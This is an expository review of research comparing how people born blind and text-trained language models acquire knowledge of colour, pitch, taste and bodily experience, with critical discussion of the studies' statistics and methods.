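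Blind people can understand how colour works in general despite missing many facts about particular objects, because the two kinds of knowledge draw on different evidence. A listener who never hears that carrots are orange can't work it out from anything else, and the subtitle counts showed that sighted people seldom mention an object's typical colour. But almost any talk about colour is evidence of which things vary in colour and why. People ask what colour a friend's new car is but not what colour her bananas are, which suggests that cars vary more. A driver who complains that a stop sign has faded reveals that its colour helps people notice it. A blind listener can miss most of these conversations, reach the same conclusion from the rest, and apply it to an object that nobody has mentioned to her.

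In the National Eye Institute's article on the study, Bedny concludes that talk conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts. But that understanding doesn't supply the facts. Someone can know why all stop signs have to look alike without knowing that they are red. Most blind people do know that school buses are yellow, which they can only have learned by being told.

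### Reasoning from the maker's purpose

Stop signs are red so that drivers will see them. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, tested whether people born blind use purposes like this to infer how a thing looks. They gave 19 blind and 59 sighted adults the names of 60 artefacts and asked how many colours each was likely to have. The artefacts were divided into 30 pairs, and the two objects in each pair had roughly the same shape. Having many colours would serve the maker's purpose for one object in the pair, by conveying information or pleasing its intended users, but would be irrelevant or distracting for the other. For example, a fairy-tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit sweets with mild painkillers.

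Some people habitually guess high and others low, so the researchers put everyone's numbers on a common scale before comparing them. They used 40 of the sighted adults as a reference group and compared the other participants with its average. They also put the questions to a text-only version of GPT-4, although the uncertainty about its training data applies here too.

| Comparison | Number of colours, all 60 objects | Differences within the 30 pairs |
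|---|---|---|
| Sighted with sighted | .72 | .86 |
| Blind with sighted | .59 | .51 |
| Blind with GPT-4 | .50 | .60 |
| Sighted with GPT-4 | .50 | .23 |

The middle column averages the correlations of individual participants, and the last column compares group averages. All the correlations except the .23 are statistically reliable.

Blind people agreed substantially with the sighted reference group on the 60 objects, though less than other sighted people did. Both groups gave more colours to the objects that benefit from colour, and by the same margin. Both also named more reds, blues and greens for things like the fairy-tale book, and more black and white for things like the manual.

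The researchers had asked 20 other sighted people how much having many colours would help each object serve its function. These ratings correlated at .84 with the sighted participants' estimates and at .82 with the blind participants'. This is what one would expect if blind people infer colours from purpose. But the raters could see, and they may have judged colour helpful to a fairy-tale book partly because they remembered colourful ones. Blind participants may also have heard some of these familiar objects described. The invented objects on the island are stronger evidence because participants could not have remembered them or heard about them before.

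People's explanations suggest the same thing. A sighted participant said of fairy-tale books, "the ones we own are colorful." A blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours get a child's attention. A participant in the blind group also said that an instruction manual should have a single colour so that people can find it among other booklets. This is a good reason, though few sighted people would think of it.

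The last column of the table is a harder test. Anyone who knows that children's things are colourful and paperwork is plain can put most of the 60 objects roughly in order, so their answers will correlate quite well with those of anyone else who knows this. Hauptman and colleagues therefore took each pair of objects and subtracted the number of colours in the plainer one from the number in the more colourful one. Suppose one group gives a fairy-tale book six more colours than a manual, and fruit sweets three more than painkillers. The correlation then depends on whether another group also gives a larger difference for the book and manual than for the sweets and painkillers. Knowing only which object in each pair is more colourful doesn't raise it.

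The two sighted samples agreed closely about the size of these gaps. Blind and sighted people agreed less, perhaps because sighted people could remember particular objects while blind people had to rely more on inference. GPT-4's gaps resembled those of the blind group and were not reliably related to those of the sighted groups.

Hauptman and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and blind people learn from language in partly different ways, since blind people's gaps matched those of the sighted and GPT-4's did not. That conclusion depends on the difference between correlations of .51 and .23, which is less secure than it looks because there were only 30 pairs. Steiger's test, a standard way to compare two correlations that have one group in common, gives a p-value of about .07 for these figures. If there were no real difference, one this large would arise by chance about seven times in a hundred.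 The lower agreement between people and GPT-4 on all 60 objects is better evidence that the model does not fully reproduce human judgments.

GPT-4's oddest answer was its estimate of how many colours scrapbooking tape has, which was 4.75 standard deviations above its own average. The blind group's estimate was half a standard deviation above average, and the sighted group's was slightly more than half below. Someone who thinks about what the tape is for will expect it to be colourful, while someone who remembers a roll may recall only one or two colours. Perhaps GPT-4's answer reflected every colour the tape comes in. This one answer could not have produced the whole pattern, because the researchers correlated ranks rather than raw numbers.

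GPT-4's more ordinary answers could come from something like a causal understanding, in which makers use colours to attract children, or from a vast store of descriptions, many of which mention colourful fairy-tale books. The second explanation is a real possibility because the model was trained on so much text. Hauptman and colleagues point out that GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, while many blind adults are unsure what colour carrots are. They add that smaller language models can be misled by how often words occur together and may call bananas green, a mistake that blind people do not seem to make.

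Questions about familiar objects can't distinguish the two processes, because both would lead to the answer that a fairy-tale book is colourful. The model's explanations can't distinguish them either. GPT-4 explained its answer about instruction manuals in a sentence that began "Most I've seen", although it has never seen one. A sighted writer would use that phrase, so it is poor evidence of how the model arrived at its number. A better test would keep the object the same but change its purpose, for example by asking about a fairy-tale book printed for an archive, which no child will ever open. If the estimate fell for the right reason across many such cases, stored descriptions would become a less likely explanation. The researchers did not test GPT-4 on such cases, and they leave the question open.

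Blind adults in this experiment inferred an object's appearance from somebody's intention. Someone who sees a brightly coloured book and guesses that it is for children infers intention from appearance, and the same everyday theory could support both inferences. Even if the blind participants learned about colour only from language, they may also have learned about purposes from experience, since they had been children, eaten sweets and tried to find one booklet among several. GPT-4 had only text about such things, but it still gave more colours to objects for which colour is useful, by about the same margin as people did.

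### Colour knowledge in the brain

The cognitive neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that blind people learn about red through words, as everyone learns about quarks or justice. If so, a blind person's brain might process "red" more like "justice" than like "cup". Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*. They scanned 12 blind and 14 sighted Mandarin speakers using functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

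The participants listened to words for things that blind people can't perceive, such as "rainbow", "red" and "island", and to related words for things they can perceive with other senses, such as "rain", "square" and "beach". The first set produced more activity than the second in the upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe, an area near the front of the side of the brain that is important for meaning, but only in the blind group. Abstract words like "freedom" also produced more activity there than concrete words like "cup", in both blind and sighted people.

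Caramazza summed up the result in the Harvard Gazette by saying that the responses for red were in the same areas as those for justice, but added that the answer was far from definitive. The published findings are more complicated, because in an area slightly further out to the side, "freedom" produced more activity than "rainbow" even in blind people. A rainbow is an object in the world whether or not a person can perceive it, and Striem-Amit and colleagues think that this area responds to the lack of any object. An area on the inner side of the lobe showed the opposite pattern to the upper area, responding more to "rain" than to "rainbow" in the blind group. Touch and hearing seem to be enough to make a concept concrete there.

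Other experiments looked at what people know about the colours of particular objects. Lu, Wang and Bi (2023), in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind*, describe their earlier finding that sighted people have this knowledge in both the posterior fusiform gyrus (on the underside of the brain, towards the back) and the upper anterior temporal lobe. People born blind have it only in the upper anterior temporal lobe. On this evidence, *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* proposes that the brain stores one form of knowledge derived from the senses and another derived from language. Sighted people have both, so the form that blind people rely on also develops in people who can see.

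The two forms of colour knowledge may also depend on each other. In 2025, *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection* reported on people whose strokes had damaged pathways between the brain's language and visual areas. According to Neuroscience News' *Color Knowledge Tied to Language-Visual Brain Circuitry*, the researchers compared how well 33 patients and 35 other adults matched objects to their typical colours. People with stronger connections did better, and activity in their visual areas carried clearer information about the colours. These people had seen such objects all their lives, but their visual knowledge of the colours still seems to have needed support from language.

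Some of the brain's responses to words stay the same without sight. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2025) scanned 21 blind and 22 sighted adults, all blindfolded, while they rated how similar pairs of words were. Researchers had previously attributed two patterns of brain activity to visual experience: a strong response to the names of living things in the precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back, and a response to verbs in the left middle temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain. The blind group showed both. In both groups, patterns of activity in the left middle temporal gyrus also distinguished verbs of light, such as "sparkle", from verbs of sound and of hand and mouth movements.

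Activity in the same brain area doesn't guarantee the same knowledge. Blind and sighted people rated verbs of light alike, but they differed somewhat over which animals were similar, even though animal names activated the same area in both groups. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* points out that in people who have been blind from early life, "visual" areas take on language and other demanding mental work, while the areas that deal in concepts change very little. The shared location is therefore not a sign that the brain simply can't adapt.

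## How far text-trained models match human judgments of colour, sound and taste

When a text-trained model agrees with sighted people about colour, the agreement must come from what people wrote. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, imagine an expedition to a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only a huge archive of writing. They ask how much a visitor could learn from it about how the inhabitants saw, heard and tasted.

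Text should preserve some information about perception, because what people see affects which colour words they use together. People who have watched a sunset write about clouds turning orange, pink and red, and hardly ever green. What people see also affects which colour words can replace each other: embers are "red" or "orange" far more often than "blue". *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* calls this link between meaning and context the distributional hypothesis. The word-statistics programs in the animal studies relied on the same link.

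A model trained to predict words does better if it recovers this pattern. If its internal states for "red" and "orange" are close together, what it learns from a sentence about red embers also improves its predictions about orange ones. If "red" were close to "turquoise" instead, what it learned from that sentence would make its predictions worse. The model can learn to arrange colours in a circle without being told to, as long as that arrangement makes people's sentences easier to predict.

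### Colour words in early models

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for this arrangement in three text-trained models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They started with 330 colour chips that 51 Americans had named, and kept the 18 most common colour terms. They placed each term in a colour space called CIELAB, at the average position of the chips people had given that name. CIELAB has one dimension for lightness, one from red to green and one from blue to yellow, and the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. To find how the models arranged the terms, the researchers put each one into the same simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and recorded the models' internal states.

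The researchers compared the two sets of distances using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that, like Spearman's, runs from −1 to 1 but usually gives lower figures. The best layer of BERT scored .24 and the best layer of ELECTRA .23. These scores are modest but reliably above zero, and the match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. Surprisingly, fastText, one of the simpler word-statistics programs, also scored .23, and a bare count of which words appear within three places of each other scored .17. In a second test, they fitted a formula that predicted a chip's position from a model's internal states. The larger models did only slightly better than the simple programs. Counting neighbouring words already provided most of the information about colour that the larger models held.

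The match was also coarse. BERT placed "violet" near "purple", "lavender", "pink" and "orange", and far from "olive" and "black", as CIELAB does, but the order within such clusters did not consistently match. Warm colours fitted better than cool ones, possibly because people communicate about warm colours more efficiently. Terms that often occur in set phrases fitted worse, which makes sense because a phrase like "white wine" gives little information about the colour white.

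Learning the colours of objects is a different problem because people rarely mention them. When researchers tested earlier text-trained models on everyday objects, the models' answers matched how often each colour appears in print with the object's name more closely than they matched people's judgments. Such a model will get the colour of elephants wrong because the phrase "white elephant" is common. The far larger GPT-3 and Google's PaLM did much better, so scale seems to overcome part of the problem.

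### Ratings of colours, sounds and flavours

Marjieh and colleagues asked models directly for similarity ratings. They tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which had learned only from text, and GPT-4, which had also learned from images. The models received musical tones as frequencies in hertz and colours as hex codes, six-character codes for the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour (#FF0000 is pure red). Each prompt explained the task, gave three pairs with people's ratings, and ended with a new pair whose rating was left blank. In the prompts printed in the 2023 preprint, for instance, two shades of orange have a similarity of .76, and red and a light blue have .02. The researchers collected ten ratings per pair from each model and correlated the averages with people's.

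| Domain | What the models received | Human data | Best model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones, in hertz | New | GPT-4 | .92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones, in decibels | Published | GPT-3.5 | .89 |
| Colour | 14 colours, as hex codes | Published | GPT-4 | .84 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds, in phonetic symbols | New | GPT-4 | .57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, by name | Published | GPT-3.5 | .54 |
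| Timbre | 12 instruments, by name | Published | GPT-3.5 | .42 |

The published version revised the preprint's colour score from .89 to .84. All three models scored above .6 on colour, so the result does not depend on GPT-4's training on images. GPT-4's advantage over the other models was also no larger for colour (.15) than for pitch or taste (.16 each), which suggests that it came from more or better text.

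For taste and loudness, nobody had rated similarity. The older experiments had recorded how often people mistook one stimulus for another, and Marjieh and colleagues converted these confusions into similarities with the formula

s = √(p₁₂p₂₁ / p₁₁p₂₂),

where p₁₂ is how often people take the first stimulus for the second, and p₁₁ is how often they identify the first correctly. If people mix up salt and a salt substitute 30 per cent of the time in each direction, and identify each correctly 60 per cent of the time, the similarity is √(.09/.36), or .5.

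The loudness score deserves the least weight because the prompt gave the decibel levels of the eight tones, which ran from 71.1 to 74.6, and subtracting one level from another would be enough to score fairly well. Subtracting frequencies would not be enough for pitch, because Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart, where one frequency is double the other, as more alike than some notes that are closer together. The models' similarity ratings also had a peak at exactly one octave. When the researchers turned GPT-3's ratings into a map, the notes formed a spiral, with each note directly above the same note an octave lower. GPT-4's ratings of colours produced the familiar colour wheel.

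#### Could the models be reciting?

The colour ratings have been in print since 1954, so they could have been in the models' training data. The loudness, taste and timbre ratings could have been too, but the human ratings for pitch and consonants were new. The researchers also worried that the models might be using memorised tables of note frequencies, so they shifted every tone by a tenth of a semitone so that none matched a standard note. GPT-4's correlation rose slightly, to .95.

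For the two new sets of ratings, Marjieh and colleagues could measure the reliability of the human data by checking how well one half of the participants predicted the other. Reliability was .95 for pitch and .63 for consonants. They conclude that GPT-4 performs on a par with people, which is generous for consonants. Because the data are noisy, even a model that gave people's true average judgments could only reach a correlation equal to the square root of the reliability, about .97 for pitch and .79 for consonants. GPT-4 came close to that limit for pitch, at .92, but fell well short for consonants, at .57.

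Because the data were new, GPT-4 could not have been reciting the ratings themselves, but it could still have been reciting what textbooks say about hearing. When the researchers asked it to explain its ratings, it mentioned octaves for 10 of the 13 pairs that were an octave apart, and it explained consonants by where in the mouth people form them. Someone deaf from birth could learn as much from a book on music theory. This is still knowledge gained from text, but it makes the task easier than the one on the deserted planet, unless the texts left there include psychology textbooks.

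Hex codes raise a similar doubt, because a model could calculate the distance between two codes without knowing anything about how colours look. The researchers therefore replaced the codes with the nearest names in a standard list, including "guppie green" and "vivid gamboge", and GPT-4 still scored .79. When they instead used the words that 17 people had come up with while looking at each colour, it scored .53, so even loose associations carry part of the structure of human colour judgments. Showing GPT-4 the colours as images gave .77, no better than the text. The comparison slightly disadvantages the images, because the image prompts had no worked examples and the researchers collected only one rating per image pair.

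#### English and Russian colour names

English speakers call both the sky and a navy uniform blue, but Russian has separate basic words for light blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*). Marjieh and colleagues asked 103 English speakers, 51 Russian speakers and the models to choose one of 15 names for each of the 330 colour chips, which the models again received as hex codes. When prompted in Russian, GPT-4 divided the blues as Russian speakers do, but not in quite the same place. It usually called 33 chips *goluboy* and 18 *siniy*, compared with 26 and 29 for Russian speakers. GPT-3.5, which was trained without images, made a similar division, so a model can learn it from text alone.

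To compare whole sets of names, the researchers used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groups agree on which pairs of chips share a name. It is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for chance. In English, agreement with people was .59 for GPT-4, .50 for GPT-3.5 and .39 for GPT-3, compared with about .74 between two human studies. GPT-4 used "turquoise" for 46 chips, while people used it for only 15. GPT-4's naming also got worse when the researchers described the chips in CIELAB coordinates, although its similarity ratings had held up. They suspect that it learned to name colours largely from the code of web pages, which contains many hex codes.

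More recently, in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rate how strongly 71 colours go with concrete and abstract concepts. Its ratings correlated strongly with people's, but GPT-4 was also trained on images, which limits what this shows about what a model can learn from text alone.

### Asking a text model to imagine seeing

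Both a model's ratings and its internal similarity structure depend on how researchers prompt it. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, compared Qwen3, a family of text-trained models, with one model trained only on images and another only on sounds. They gave Qwen3 the captions of 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and gave the vision model the pictures themselves.

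Their measure looks at each item's nearest neighbours. For a given picture, the researchers find the ten other pictures that are closest to it inside the vision model, and the ten other captions that are closest to its caption inside the language model. If three of the ten belong to the same items, the score for that picture is .3. In general,

score = average of |Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ| / k,

where Nᵢ and Mᵢ are the two sets of neighbours for item i, and k is the number of neighbours in each set. The measure needs no translation between the two models, because it only asks which items each one puts close together.

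When the prompt told Qwen3 to imagine seeing what a caption described, and the model then wrote roughly 100 words, its similarity structure moved towards that of the vision model and away from that of the sound model. Telling it to imagine hearing the scene had the opposite effect. For example, one caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, a fried rice dish wrapped in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's neighbours included captions for a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to see, it wrote about rice, egg and shrimp, and the neighbours were captions for other plates of food.

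The paper's title overstates the result. The cue worked only if the model went on to write something, and the match weakened when the researchers removed the sensory words from its text. "Describe" also worked better than "imagine". The cue therefore seems to bring out what the model has already learned about how things look by getting it to write a description. Adding random visual words to the captions made the match worse, so the details have to be right. The cue sometimes misled the model, as when a map of a Martian crater called Suess prompted it to guess about Dr. Seuss.

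Telling a Qwen3 model to imagine seeing pictures had only a small practical benefit. When the model had to answer 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, the instruction raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14. Its score did not improve on questions that depended on calculation or translation.

### Whether text and vision models converge

Wang and colleagues built on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, models trained on text, images or sound will come to represent the world in the same underlying way as they improve. If that were true without exception, a learner's senses would hardly matter in the long run. Two papers from 2026 test the hypothesis and reach different conclusions.

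Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that the original evidence came from too few pictures. A set of 1,024 pictures may include only a handful of other vehicles to match with a photograph of a car, so a vision model and a language model will both match it with those. Among millions of pictures, the vision model's closest matches are cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's are captions that mention the same make of car. With ten nearest neighbours per item, the overlap between text and images was .135 for 1,024 items and .008 for 15 million. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data did not show this drop. The overlap between text and images also stayed steady when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so the two kinds of model do agree about broad categories. The match stopped improving with the newest language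 models.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute that last result to the captions, which in the Wikipedia collection are short and often barely describe the picture. With careful human descriptions, language models that scored higher on a broad knowledge test also matched a vision model better (a correlation of .66 across 21 models). The trend held when the researchers cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. It did not appear with a mathematics test, as expected if the match reflects knowledge of the world rather than general ability. The best overlap between text and images was a little above .3, compared with about .5 for two models of the same kind.

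Better captions don't resolve the objection about sample size, since Herbst and colleagues drew their main results from samples of 1,024 pictures. But the two groups agree that text-trained models and vision models divide the world into much the same kinds of things, and that a substantial gap remains. Koepke and colleagues' evidence suggests that the gap is mostly within each kind. A text-trained model can tell cars from boats, but it will differ from a model trained on photographs over which two cars are most alike. Similarly, many people born blind know the broad arrangement of colours but not the finer order.

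### Which point is red

Everything so far concerns distances, which don't identify the point that corresponds to the red people see. For example, four colours could be spaced evenly round a wheel in the order red, yellow, green, blue, with neighbours 1 apart and opposites 2 apart. If a woman blind from birth knew all six distances, then gained sight and saw four patches of colour that looked to her exactly that far apart, she couldn't tell from the distances alone which name belonged to which patch, because every colour has two neighbours at distance 1 and one opposite at distance 2.

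Of the 24 ways to assign the four names, eight fit, because she can turn the wheel by a quarter, a half or three-quarters, or leave it alone, and in each case also flip it over, without changing any distance. If someone points out the red patch, two assignments remain, because green must be the patch opposite but yellow and blue could be either way round. Pointing out green next would tell her nothing new, but pointing out yellow would let her identify blue too, so two well-chosen labels are enough for all four colours.

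Real colours are less regular than this, which makes them easier to match to names. If every pair were a different distance apart, only one assignment would fit, and in principle she could name the patches without any labels. But she would need to know the distances accurately, and text and vision seem to differ on fine distinctions. She would also need the patches themselves, and a model without a camera has nothing to attach the names to, however accurate its distances are. Even a correct assignment would leave open what the colours look like to anyone else, because on this wheel a person who saw yellow as others see blue, and vice versa, would give the same similarity ratings as everyone else.

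Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a text-trained model can infer the remaining labels from a few. The points of the compass have the same arrangement as the four-colour wheel. Patel and Pavlick observe that a lost walker who learns which way is north also knows which way is south. If someone points east and tells her it is north, she will conclude that west is south, which follows from what she was told.

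Researchers gave GPT-3 and several smaller models a text grid of zeros with a single 1 in it. The prompt labelled examples from one part of the compass, such as north, east and north-east, and the model had to name directions that the prompt had not labelled. To check whether the models were reciting memorised answers, the researchers also rotated the labels, which made the usual answers wrong but preserved the relations among the directions. In another version, they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed those relations.

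GPT-3's first answer was right 30 per cent of the time in the ordinary world, 29 per cent in the rotated ones and 8 per cent in the random one. Guessing among the eight directions would be right 13 per cent of the time. GPT-3's top three answers included the right one about 60 per cent of the time, with or without rotation. The smaller models did little better than chance. GPT-3 was therefore using the relations among the directions, though not very reliably.

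Colours were harder, and there were more labels to choose from. The model received the names and the red, green and blue values of 63 of the 367 colours, and had to name others from their values. It was right 23 per cent of the time in the true world, 21 per cent in the rotated ones and 11 per cent in the random one. The scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". Still, the model's answers were on average 96 units from the right colour, compared with 175 for colour names chosen at random. The researchers acknowledge that these numbers are only a stand-in for perception, and that an image from a camera would be much harder to put into text.

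Murphy and Brostow (2026) attached words to images in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they calculated the change to a model's internal state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a single rotation that would turn one model's set of changes into another's. They fitted the rotation on 1,446 words and tested it on objects not among them.

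In one test, researchers took the change from "dog" to "elephant" in the internal representations of Llama, a text-trained model, and rotated it. They then added it to the representation of one half of a picture of two dogs in Qwen3-VL, a model that can process images. Qwen3-VL's output then identified an elephant in that half and a dog in the other. Across many pairs of objects and four language models, one of which had learned from images, this method worked 92 per cent of the time. It never worked when the researchers scrambled the words before fitting the rotation.

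Qwen3-VL had learned from pictures and text together, so its vision was already tied to words. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the experiment with 19 image classifiers trained without text, although people had sorted the training pictures into 1,000 named categories. Even when they used nearly 600 of those names as labels, the rotated changes had only 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own changes. About two-thirds of that effect also went to closely related categories, so a change meant to produce one breed of dog would tend to favour other breeds too.

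## Where text-trained models depart from human concepts of the senses and the body

Marjieh and colleagues found close matches between models and people on pitch and colour, but their questions concerned differences within a single sense. A person who knows what a flower is also knows which senses and parts of the body it involves. People look at flowers, smell them and pick them by hand, but rarely use their legs. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested how much of this knowledge models have for about 4,442 English words.

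Xu and colleagues took the human ratings from two published collections. Seven features came from the Glasgow Norms, for which 829 people rated how good or bad a thing is (valence), how exciting or calming it is (arousal), how much in control the word makes a person feel (dominance), how large the thing is, how strongly it is associated with men or women, how concrete it is, and how easy it is to imagine. The researchers call these features non-sensorimotor because none refers to a particular sense or body part. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through actions with five parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso, and through six senses, the sixth being interoception, the feeling of what is going on inside one's own body.

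GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. The researchers gave the models nearly the same instructions as they gave the human raters. When they asked how much a model itself experienced things by sensing or moving, they kept getting the reply that it had no body, so they asked about "human beings" instead.

People disagree about hard questions such as how much they use the torso to experience a flower, so a low correlation between a model and a person doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between every two people who had rated the same words, and between each run of a model and each person. If the model's correlations with people were not reliably lower than people's correlations with one another, they counted the model as no less human-like than another person.

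This standard is fairly lenient. Each person's ratings include personal quirks, so a model that gave the average human answer would agree with a typical person more closely than another person would. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached this higher level of agreement for valence, arousal and dominance. The table shows the number of features on which each model met the standard.

| Model | Learned from | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
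|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

The two text-trained models never met it for a sense or a part of the body.

Looking at one feature at a time can miss how features combine. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but people think of pasta as more like noodles because it also looks and tastes like them. Xu and colleagues used several features at once to measure how similar concepts are to each other, then compared the models' results with people's. OpenAI's two models matched people nearly as well on the senses as on the non-sensorimotor features, but much worse on movement. Google's two models did about equally badly on the senses and on movement, so the weakness on movement is the more consistent finding.

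Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for why text-trained models depart from human concepts of movement. People may seldom describe their movements, which would leave models little to learn from, or concepts of movement may depend more on the experience of moving. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, and studying people born without the relevant limbs provides a better test.

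### What the ratings measure

The researchers collected the ratings from OpenAI's models in May and June 2023 and tested Gemini 1.0, so the counts are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Ratings are also an indirect measure of a concept. They record how strongly flowers are associated with smell, but not what a rose smells like or how to pick one without getting pricked. A model could match human ratings just because "flower" and "smell" often occur together. It could also know a lot about smells and still give different ratings because it uses the scale differently from people.

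Another difficulty is that the raters saw each word by itself. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, had people rate 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each, because a wooden table and a data table involve the body very differently. They found that ratings of single words mostly reflect the dominant meaning. When GPT-4 rated the words in sentences, it agreed with people reasonably well. People agreed with one another less about actions than about the senses: a typical person's ratings had a correlation with everyone else's of .64 for the senses and about .5 for actions. This disagreement makes the action ratings noisier, but it doesn't explain why models did so badly on them, since Xu and colleagues compared the models with people who disagreed in the same way.

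The features on which models did best include whether something is good or bad, whether it is exciting or calming, and whether it leaves a person in control. These are the features closest to what people want, and they matter in almost any request. Even GPT-3.5's ratings of valence (how good or bad something is) correlated at .90 with the human averages. This supports the premise that language conveys what people want at least as well as it conveys colours.

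Every model except GPT-4 fell well short of people on interoception, which also matters to wants because it includes hunger. A person who asks for a hot bath wants something pleasant and relaxing, and a text-trained model can probably rate a bath correctly on both qualities. The ratings can't show whether the model has also learned at what temperature a bath stops being pleasant.

### How blind people rate the same senses

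Blind people did almost the same task in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*. Seventeen blind Dutch speakers and 17 sighted people rated 100 nouns for the same six senses. The blind participants had all lost their sight by the age of five, 12 of them at birth. The researchers asked how much "people" experience each thing through each sense, because they expected blind participants to answer zero for vision if asked about themselves. Xu and colleagues had changed their question to the models in the same way.

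Blind participants rated touch higher than sighted ones did, at 3.35 against 2.74 on a scale from 0 to 5. The difference appeared for musical instruments, fabrics, foods and things with a strong smell. It did not appear for animals, which included species few people have handled, such as alligators and storks. The two groups' average ratings for vision did not reliably differ (4.09 for blind participants and 4.36 for sighted ones), so the blind participants knew how much sighted people rely on it.

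Blind participants seem to have known the general role of vision better than which particular things it matters for, much as blind people understand how colour works without knowing that carrots are orange. Across the 100 words, blind and sighted participants' average ratings correlated at .93 for touch and .94 for smell, but only .55 for vision. Blind participants rated kerosene as more visual than sighted participants did, and perfume as less visual, possibly because they don't know what perfume bottles look like.

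Touch can partly make up for missing sight because the two senses give some of the same information, such as shape and texture. A blind person who rates a handbag as strongly tactile may be reporting something that sighted people notice less. A text-trained model has no senses, so when its ratings differ from people's, the difference can't come from sensory experience. Blind people's ratings and a model's ratings could therefore correlate equally weakly with sighted people's ratings for quite different reasons.

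### Training a model on human ratings

Models can improve a great deal at this task with a small amount of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrow set of examples. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. The correlation between the model's similarity structure and people's rose from .19 to .72.

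This could mean that training on the ratings gave the model new information about the senses, or that it helped the model express information it already had. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation. After training, the model's ratings for "shouter" peaked for hearing and the mouth, as people's do. Ratings of other words can help with "shouter" only if the model already has some information about what a shouter does. Training on Dutch words also improved the ratings of English ones. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the match with people's ratings for movement rose from .11 to .35.

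The model's ratings before fine-tuning suggest the same thing. Its ratings for vision had no positive correlation with people's (−.08). Because the model could describe photographs, it probably had trouble with the task rather than lacking information about which things people see. It had to give a bare number for one word at a time, with no examples of how people use the scale.

However, GPT-4o-mini had also learned from images, so what it already knew may not have come from text. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using one of the simpler word-statistics programs, which had learned only from Chinese web pages and news. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts a human rating from a weighted sum of the numbers in a word's list, then tested it on words they had left out of the fitting.

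The predictions correlated with people's ratings at .62 on average, from .39 for taste to .78 for vision, with the five body parts in between. For "breakfast", people rated taste at 4.5 out of 5 and the formula predicted 3.0. Text therefore contains a good deal of information about which senses and movements go with which things, even for words the formula had no ratings for. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues' study, point out that if language carries rich sensory information, linguistic and bodily knowledge become hard to separate.

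The formula still needed human ratings to determine which patterns in the text go with taste and which with touch, and GPT-4o-mini may have needed them to learn how people use the scale. But fine-tuning didn't produce a general understanding of the body. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on multiple-choice questions about the senses instead, its ratings hardly improved.

### Whether pictures help

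Adding pictures to a model's training might supply some of the sensory information that text leaves out, and Xu and colleagues found some support for this. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the features that people's ratings link to vision, such as how easy a thing is to imagine. The strength of that link accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement across features, compared with 26 per cent for the improvement from PaLM to Gemini. The models also improved on touch, which makes sense because people can usually see the things they touch.

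But much of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 may have come from better training on text rather than from pictures. In the comparison with individual people, GPT-3.5 fell 2.79 standard deviations short on taste and GPT-4 only .05, although people's ratings of taste are almost unrelated to their ratings of vision. Gemini, which also learned from pictures, failed every comparison on the senses and on movement. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-trained model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

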